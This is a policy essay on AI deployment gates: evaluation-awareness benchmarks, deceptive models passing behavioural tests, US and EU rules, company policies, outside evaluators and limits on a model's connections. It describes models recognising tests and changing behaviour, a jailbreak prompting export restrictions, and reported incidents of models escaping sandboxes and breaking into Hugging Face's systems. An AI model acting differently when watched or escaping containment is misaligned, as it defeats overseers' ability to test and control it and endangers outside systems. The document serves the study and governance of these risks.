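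These are good arguments against demanding a complete explanation of a model. A gate could require much less, perhaps only evidence of whether a model's internal state differs when it gives an answer that the information available to it suggests is false. Ball himself expects engineers to make models fairly predictable. The commentary recommends studying patterns across many neurons, much as ARI's representation interpretability does, and using them to make models more honest. A regulator could accept the whole commentary and still ask for evidence from inside a model.

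Both arguments also count against behavioural testing. A finite set of tests misses unusual cases, just as a short explanation does. And if running a network is the only way to learn what it will do, tests show only how it behaves on the inputs someone tried.

### Models that recognize tests

A behavioural gate relies on a model acting in tests roughly as it will in use. This is less certain if the model can tell the two apart. Researchers measure this ability by showing a model records of tests and real use and asking which are which. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. On a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, cited by Konrad and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

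*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested 12 models on a newer collection of 746 records. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of three companies' families. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, although Haiku is also a smaller model. The numbers depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 on the new collection, and using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a model's score by as much as 0.08.

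These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often models would notice without being asked, assuming the models answer honestly. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice. However, some models can distinguish tests from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

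Developers acknowledge the problem in their own models. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model recognized tests at significant rates and that its output did not always show this. OpenAI listed the same ability among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one advanced model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable. Under a deployment gate, whether such a model went on sale would depend on who bore the burden of proof.

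More realistic tests may reduce the problem. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks* reported that under OpenAI's older methods, its GPT-5.2 model recognized tests with a probability of 99.72 per cent. A new method that imitates real use reduced this to 5.12 per cent, close to the 5.38 per cent rate at which the model mistook ordinary traffic for tests. If outside evaluators can reproduce OpenAI's figures, much of the problem may be due to artificial tests rather than behavioural testing itself. But a test that closely resembles ordinary use would rarely include the extraordinary situations that worried Filan.

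Konrad and colleagues propose using several independent groups of evaluators, with open methods but confidential test material, and publishing the groups' disagreements. This should catch more errors than a single evaluator would, and leave a record when evaluators fail. But it may not be enough, because a deceptive model can do as well in tests as an honest one, as Hubinger and Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu reason that adding evaluators who also look only at behaviour would therefore not help tell the two apart.

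Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are adequate for claims about bias or robustness, and for showing that a model has a particular ability, but not for proving that it has no hidden objective. They do not think interpretability is mature enough to supply that proof either, and would start with a voluntary pilot in which outside evaluators check a few narrow kinds of internal evidence. They say they would substantially revise their position if existing evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.

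### Where the licensing analogy holds

Credit probably fits the licensing model best. A lender makes thousands of similar decisions and learns within a few years which borrowers repaid, though not whether the people it refused would have. Each mistake mainly harms one applicant. American law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, which is why Konrad and colleagues rate the field highly for accountability and contestability.

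Software that supports clinical decisions also fits fairly well. A doctor can review the basis for a recommendation and reject it, and the patient's later condition often shows whether the doctor or the software was right. The weak point is the lack of monitoring, but hospitals and manufacturers could do more of it without learning anything about the model's internals.

In both fields, an AI system can be compared with an existing way of doing the work. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes a default of not deploying an opaque system unless it clearly improves outcomes, streamlines a process or saves resources. A lender can apply that default by comparing the system with the method the lender used before. The default is much harder to apply to a new general-purpose system that will do work nobody has done before.

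The comparison with surgeons is weaker for such a system, because a surgeon's examiners know a great deal about her beforehand. She has the same kind of mind as they do, learned much as they did, and has ordinary reasons to avoid killing a patient or losing her licence. They can reasonably expect her to operate much the same way alone as she does under supervision. A model's examiners cannot assume any of this. The consultants' experiment shows how oddly a model's abilities may be distributed, and if training has given it goals, its examiners may not share them. A lawsuit threatens only the company that deploys it. Any flaw in a model is also repeated in every copy, unlike a flaw in one surgeon.

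The analogy also assumes that nobody can look inside the expert. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that AI systems can be inspected mechanistically in ways that human brains cannot. Licensing boards have never been able to read a surgeon's intentions directly, so their practice is little evidence of whether they would have ignored a reliable way to do it.

The analogy is weakest for rare, catastrophic failures. Monitoring, appeals and revocation can prevent a failure from recurring, but that does not help if the first one is catastrophic. Testing before deployment would have to be very extensive. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, evaluators would need about three million tests without one. Even then, the calculation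 holds only if the tests are representative of real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

Regulators accept tests as evidence against rare disasters in aviation and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how those products fail than about how AI fails, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions the products will meet. Advanced AI systems do not yet have comparable limits.

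Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and they call it necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They still reject it as a universal gate, partly because a clinical study found a 53-point gap between the hazards that researchers could detect inside a model and those reflected in its output. Although they call internal inspection necessary in some cases, none of the six parts of Verification Coverage is reserved for internal evidence, and a deployment could score 1 on all six without any. A regulator who wanted to require internal inspection in those cases would have to write the requirement into Verifier Strength and decide which deployments are dangerous enough to need it.

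## What current laws and company policies require before release

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get official approval before they release a general-purpose AI model. The laws that cover the most capable models mostly require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. At the start of December 2026, Congress had several stricter bills before it but had passed none of them. Some would let officials or a judge stop a model. None of these laws and bills requires evidence from inside a model before release, and neither do the leading companies' own policies.

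### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

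In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept and promise to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks stay within those limits. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale. This has the form of a deployment gate, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether its model meets them.

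The Code leaves the choice of tests largely to the company. Its examples are mostly behavioural, such as benchmarks, adversarial testing, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also lists, as possible safety measures, ways to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. This is the text some models write before they answer. An inspector can learn more from it than from the answer alone, but it is still an output and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

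The Act requires evaluation tools that reflect "the state of the art" but does not prescribe interpretability. Prescribing it would have required the drafters to choose a method from an immature field, the same difficulty that led Amodei to oppose a mandate in 2025. The current wording could eventually make interpretability a requirement without a new law, because if a tool could reliably detect hidden objectives, a competent evaluation would have to include it.

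Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model it is concerned about, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. This power is most useful after release, since providers do not need permission to start selling. It also has limited reach inside companies, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the market. Models used only for internal work usually fall outside those duties, a gap that Kwon and Casper criticized.

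### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. All three laws center on disclosure, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the rules by the lawyer Tam.

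An audit could reveal that a company broke its published commitments. But the company writes most of those commitments itself, so an auditor would have no interpretability work to check unless the company had promised some. None of the three laws requires an official's approval before a model is released.

California's law covers internal deployment, which most gates do not. Large developers' safety frameworks must address catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the developers must send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This gives the state some information about unreleased models, but the state cannot stop a company from using them.

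Two other California bills cover AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to register with the state. Neither bill would require developers to pass an audit before release.

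### The restriction on Anthropic's models

The US government relied on voluntary review for most of 2026. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office and signed a new one on 2 June 2026. PPC Land reported that the new order set up a voluntary pre-release review of what it calls covered frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for the government.

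Ten days later, on 12 June, the government nonetheless issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had discovered a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton adds that the government had not systematically evaluated the model or determined that it was riskier than its rivals.

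The directive also cut off Anthropic's Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Officials did not explain why they changed their minds or what had made the models safe.

Of the five things a gate has to settle, only two were clear in this case, who decides and what happens after a refusal. Nobody had announced which models the restriction could cover or what evidence would trigger it, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet to get its models back. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and met a very different response. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance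 and fully autonomous weapons.

The directive did have the speed that a safety regulator would want. The government could not have acted so soon after a warning if it had first had to complete a formal evaluation. A standing rule could keep that speed by allowing short emergency suspensions and requiring officials to justify any extension with evidence.

### Proposals for a federal gate

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, once the agency had the expertise and staff. CAISI would assess a model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

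The Institute for Security and Technology argues that OpenAI's design is not really a gate, because the evaluator cannot withhold permission. The institute considers published findings combined with later liability workable for most risks, but not for catastrophes, which lawsuits cannot undo. Because permission is automatic after the deadline, the design would also constrain developers least when the agency was busiest. The institute suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a short extension. It grants that the design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

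Under OpenAI's proposal, assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers above a certain level of capability, including their most capable internal deployments and their progress toward self-improving AI. The assessors would report to CAISI but have no power to halt the work.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of models up to 30 days before release. That window suits tests that evaluators have already prepared, but it would probably be too short for a new investigation of a large model's internals. A law based on it would therefore favour behavioural evaluation, even if its wording also allowed interpretability work. Someone would also have to decide what happens when reviewers need longer, as with OpenAI's deadline.

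Third Way would make vetting compulsory and forbid the release of any model that failed. Sexton proposes that the rule cover models above some level of training volume and capability, and that the review decide only whether a model is safe to release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block or release a model would be temporary and as reversible as possible. He does not say what evidence would prove a model safe, so his proposal would allow internal inspection but not require it.

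Sexton considers making either CAISI or licensed private companies called Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs) the gatekeeper. CAISI already has government expertise and could more easily use classified information, but a direct federal veto would invite interference from the White House. Government agencies can also be slow, and developers release new models every few months. IVOs would be more distant from politicians, but the developers they checked would pay their fees. Either option would need a stronger CAISI, and Sexton wants to raise its budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million.

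The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that private verifiers are necessary yet. Governments usually turn to them when there are too many assessments to do directly, but only about five companies develop frontier models. Government evaluators could probably start sooner, and the companies they examine would not be paying them.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, relies on IVOs. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The bill does not quite create a deployment gate because, as Sexton notes, it never requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

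Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the September draft of a bill negotiated in the Senate would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The Secure AI Act, also in the Senate, would not let the government block unsafe models.

### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic's position on a federal gate changed between June and November 2026. Amodei had previously backed disclosure laws. In a June essay, he explained that such laws were not enough but had seemed to be all that was possible while AI's radical effects were still in the future. The framework Anthropic published with the essay proposed that Congress give the government the power to block dangerous systems, as Amodei had called for.

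According to Quartz, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. At least one qualified independent evaluator would review the results. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations.

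In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft gave the government a much narrower power to block models than the June framework had. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft did not include AI-accelerated AI development, the fourth danger in the June framework, as grounds for blocking.

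Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. No other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. These limits would make another order like the June directive much harder to issue. Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in that, although requiring evidence before a judge would also protect its competitors.

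The draft puts the burden of proof on the government, so an inconclusive test would not stop a release. Because the draft requires a billion-dollar risk, regulators would also have to show the danger of something that has not yet happened. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed involved damage on that scale or widespread deaths.

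Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. But the draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told reporters that they would therefore compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. He still called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on overriding state laws was imprecise and that it would rewrite that part.

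On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a different outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for a law as part of a wider argument for slowing AI development enough to make it safe. He would require risk assessments when a developer starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, as well as before commercial release. The government or third parties it approved would test the models, and authorities could halt training, internal use or release through a defined procedure. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that he also wanted authorities to be able to stop a model whose safeguards fell short of a standard set for its capabilities. Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through lack of care.

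This outline covers internal deployment more thoroughly than the June framework or the October draft. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can see what is happening inside it, but none of his five principles requires developers to examine a model's internals. The authorities that set standards for each level of capability could add such a requirement later.

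Some critics want to go further than deployment gates. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning "superintelligent" AI. A ban would remove the need to choose a passing standard, but it would still require a test to determine which systems it covers.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for some federal law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects that a bill with that much support might have to be too weak to be much use.

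### What companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases a model's safeguards on how dangerous its abilities are. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

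Anthropic's revision removes the commitment to pause when competitors are close, which is when Filan's assumption that developers will hold back a dangerous system is weakest. A company can reasonably argue that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. The revision is a sign that even a company that takes the danger seriously may not want to be bound to pause alone.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, into two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

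In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to maintain internal controls and to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It gives the auditors no veto, so its effect on a release depends on what each company lets them see and how the company responds.

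The table leaves out interpretability because the answer is the same in every row: it may count as evidence, but nobody requires it.

| Rule or proposal | Systems covered | Main evidence | Who decides | Can it block release? | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer's evaluations and report | Developer, with the Commission able to intervene | Yes, mostly after release | Mostly outside the Act |
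| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large developers' frontier models | Safety frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Developer | No | California requires risk assessments |
| US directive of June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | A reported jailbreak | Federal officials | Yes, for nearly three weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI's proposal | Most capable models | CAISI's tests | Developer | No | Periodic assessments |
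| Third Way's proposal | Models above a size and capability threshold | Independent review | CAISI or private verifiers | Yes | Reviews during development, but the gate is at release |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models | Private verifiers' findings | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, by emergency order | Yes, including development |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Very large models from the biggest developers | Developer's tests and an outside review | In the draft, a federal judge | Yes, on narrow grounds in the draft | The draft allows a judge to halt use |
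| Amodei's November principles | Models at or near the frontier | Risk assessments and outside tests | Public authority | Yes | Yes, including training |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's models | Risk reports | Anthropic | Only if Anthropic chooses | Partly |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's models | Capability tests and safeguard reviews | OpenAI | Only if OpenAI chooses | At the Critical level |
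| White House Accord | Six signatories' systems | Internal controls and outside audits | Each company | No | Left to each company |

### What outside evaluators can see

Nearly all the newer proposals depend on outside evaluators, who can check a model's internals only if its developer gives them access. The most extensive access that a leading developer has described began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those its own risk teams use. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

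METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says researchers had worried about companies using publication limits and control over information to influence independent reviews. Anthropic can still remove material in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and privileged legal advice. If METR thinks a deletion is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

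Other evaluators get less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes a three-tier system. In the lowest tier, organizations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when the system began. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement for its own models.

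Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company understands about its systems and what its evaluators understand. The company compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

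Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's staff do not see model architecture by default, because they may also work for other developers and Anthropic fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's staff can probably read the results of Anthropic's interpretability research, but they would find it harder to check those results independently without knowing how the model is built. The British certificate would have gone further by giving examiners access to the model's parameters.

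## Limiting what an AI system can act on

One approach to safety focuses on what a model is connected to, because a regulator can find this out without seeing the model's parameters or architecture. It aims to weaken capability-actuator coupling, which is how directly a system's abilities connect to channels for using them. A model that knows how to attack a power grid can do much less damage if it can only write answers for an engineer to read, even if nobody understands how it works.

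A system that produces only text can still affect the world, because people can act on what they read. Daniel Filan counted a computer screen that a person watches as an actuator that could cause a catastrophe, along with the ability to send things over the internet. He did so in the discussion of his 2020 post, *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, after Rohin Shah asked why the line between training and deployment mattered, since systems also act during training. Filan replied that he was assuming a system in training would not control any such actuator.

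Filan set aside the problem of how to tell when a system first gains a dangerous channel, hoping somebody else would solve it. He also had doubts about interpretability methods that run a network to study it, if the network's outputs could reach a dangerous actuator. He thought such methods might be acceptable in a suitable isolated environment. If he is right, even an interpretability gate would depend partly on isolation.

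### One model with four sets of connections

Suppose an electricity company buys a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and wants to use it to protect its own systems. The company could set it up in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | Worst harm within reach | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text adviser: engineers type questions and read the answers | An engineer installs a "repair" that lets attackers in, or a dishonest employee uses the answers to plan an attack | Engineers do every step themselves, and the model cannot test its advice |
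| Read-only data: the model also reads the company's code and records but cannot change them | The same harms, with advice tailored to the company's weak points, and answers that reveal passwords or customer data | Engineers still make and test every repair |
| Isolated test environment: the model runs code on a copy of the company's systems | A wrecked copy, or a bad repair that engineers move to the real systems; if the isolation fails, the harms in the next row | The company has to build and update the copy, and repairs wait until someone moves them |
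| Live internet access and credentials: the model logs in and changes real systems | A blackout, or attacks on other organizations, before anyone notices | Little, apart from the cost of supervision |

A model can take only actions that it is able to carry out and that its connections allow, so it can do no more harm than the worst action those connections allow. A regulator could work out that limit from a list of the connections and what each one permits, without knowing the model's goals.

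The limit holds only if the model cannot enlarge C. A text adviser might persuade an engineer to give it a password, and a model in a test environment might break out. How far C could grow depends on M, so the company still has to know how good the model is at persuasion and hacking. The company may not need to know whether the model would try to escape if it is sure the model couldn't. This approach therefore relies mostly on testing what the model can do, which Hubinger trusted more than testing what it aims to do.

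The table also simplifies the middle cases. Read-only access to the company's files is safer than read-only access to the live internet, because requesting a web page sends a message to the site that hosts it. A text adviser can do more harm when more people use it. Bad advice to one engineer might damage one company, but the same model could give the same advice to engineers at hundreds of companies on the same day.

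### Aguirre's two out of three

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, applies a related idea to whole classes of AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how many kinds of tasks they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do cognitive work). He would allow systems that are high in one or two of these properties, but not systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

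AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is highly capable but narrow. A small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and need more careful management. A self-driving car is autonomous and drives well, but it can't do anything else. A personal assistant could be general and autonomous if its abilities were modest. A very capable general system could answer questions as long as it was largely unable to act on its own.

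Autonomy is the property closest to actuators, but the two are distinct. An assistant that holds a company's passwords but waits for approval before each step has powerful actuators and little autonomy, so a regulator who limited only autonomy would have to trust the approval step. An agent left alone in a sealed test environment has plenty of autonomy but nothing outside to act on, so a regulator who limited only actuators would have to trust that the environment stays sealed.

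Aguirre would enforce his rule partly through the courts, because he expects regulation to take years. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. In some cases, individuals would face criminal liability. Developers whose systems lacked one of the properties, or who could guarantee that one was manageable, would have a "safe harbor" and be liable only if they were at fault. A judge could also order a company to stop clearly dangerous work.

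Strict liability is weaker than a deployment gate because a company could release the system and take the risk. Aguirre hopes that executives who are personally at risk will not build such systems until they can control them. He also wants regulation that would eventually require guarantees of safety and controllability before development and deployment. To prevent superintelligence, he proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. Some chips could enforce these caps by ceasing to run unless an authority kept renewing their licence.

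*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same Keep The Future Human essay, says that a guarantee for a system with some autonomy should include a numerical probability that the system will exceed its limits and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, so they might be able to prove something about the software that surrounds a model and controls its connections long before they can prove anything similar about the model itself.

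Aguirre argues that the world would lose surprisingly little by keeping this gate closed. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Scientists could use many such tools without handing their work over to a general autonomous system. He concedes that some cures would arrive later, which he considers a real loss, but he thinks it is better to wait because people can still collect the benefits later and might never recover from a disaster. That argument is weaker for people who would die before a cure arrives.

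A bigger difficulty, noted in a footnote to the chapter, is that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A customer could connect a model that only answers questions to a program that carries out its answers and sends back the results as the next question. The developer can watch for this if it runs the model on its own servers. If it has published the parameters, anyone can make such connections and probably remove the built-in safeguards, so Aguirre also wants strong restrictions on public release.

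He suggests training systems with a limited ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Shah had listed similar possibilities in his 2020 reply to Filan, including systems that have no goals that a catastrophe would serve, and systems trained to avoid actions with very large effects. Shah found these more plausible than developers understanding a dangerous system mechanistically and then deciding not to release it. But all these approaches change the model's behavior or goals, so a regulator would have to check that the training had worked, which is harder than checking a list of connections.

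### Controls on users, tools and actions

Most practical measures are much less strict than Aguirre's rule. They leave a powerful model available but restrict who can use it, what it can access, or which of its actions take effect.

Staged access gives new abilities first to people who seem likely to use them well. OpenAI started one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, individuals prove their identity online, companies apply for their teams through an OpenAI representative, and security researchers can apply for an invitation to the most permissive tier. In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the top tier the GPT-5.4-Cyber model. Identity checks make it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but they don't stop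 a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer.

Setting permissions for each tool deals with that problem more directly. A model that summarizes documents does not need to send email, and one that tests code does not need the password to the live service. OpenAI applied this principle to its own research after a security incident in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools able to reach the internet, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them.

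A company can require a person to approve actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. Reviewing every action is rarely practical. If an agent attempts a thousand actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes more than eight hours, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully before the end. Limiting approval to irreversible actions makes the work manageable, but somebody has to identify them in advance. A series of small, reversible changes can also add up to an irreversible one.

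Other checks work at the point of harm and do not involve the AI system. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and find out who is buying. This check works as well whether the customer got help from a chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook, so it still protects people after a developer's own safeguards have failed. But it depends on all the suppliers taking part, and it works only against harms that require a purchase from one of a few suppliers, which attacks on computer systems do not. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is to repair flaws before attackers find them, which is a good reason to give defenders early access to a capable model.

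### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

OpenAI used staged access on a much more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that no earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. According to OpenAI, "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company's own estimate of the danger therefore depends on what tools and access the model has.

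OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers, and planned to offer it later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers would get the same model with stricter safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

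These restrictions are weaker than isolation. An ordinary customer's Astra can still run long tasks with tools, so the safeguards have to recognize which uses are dangerous. OpenAI warned that its checks might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitoring system pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task that a customer's own software runs through OpenAI's API stops instead.

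OpenAI has a financial reason to relax these limits. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic faced a similar choice in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

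OpenAI went much further later in September, suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 20 September, a model in training had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October. Stopping tool use is about the simplest way to limit what a model can act on, since a model without tools can only produce text. Stopping it also did not require OpenAI to find out why the model had behaved as it did. An interpretability gate would have required that explanation, or at least a reliable sign that the behaviour would not recur.

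When training resumed, OpenAI kept its most capable models off the open internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that the models instead use a large, indexed collection of stored web pages and simulated online environments. Models can practise searching and browsing there without affecting anyone else's systems. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

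### The failures of isolation

The most serious evidence against this approach is that OpenAI's models have repeatedly escaped environments meant to contain them. In July 2026, agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the test environment had given the models no direct access to the internet. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

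Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside the test environment. OpenAI was therefore relying on isolation in place of those safeguards when the isolation failed. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the case supports combining isolation with other safeguards, although the company is judging an event that it failed to prevent.

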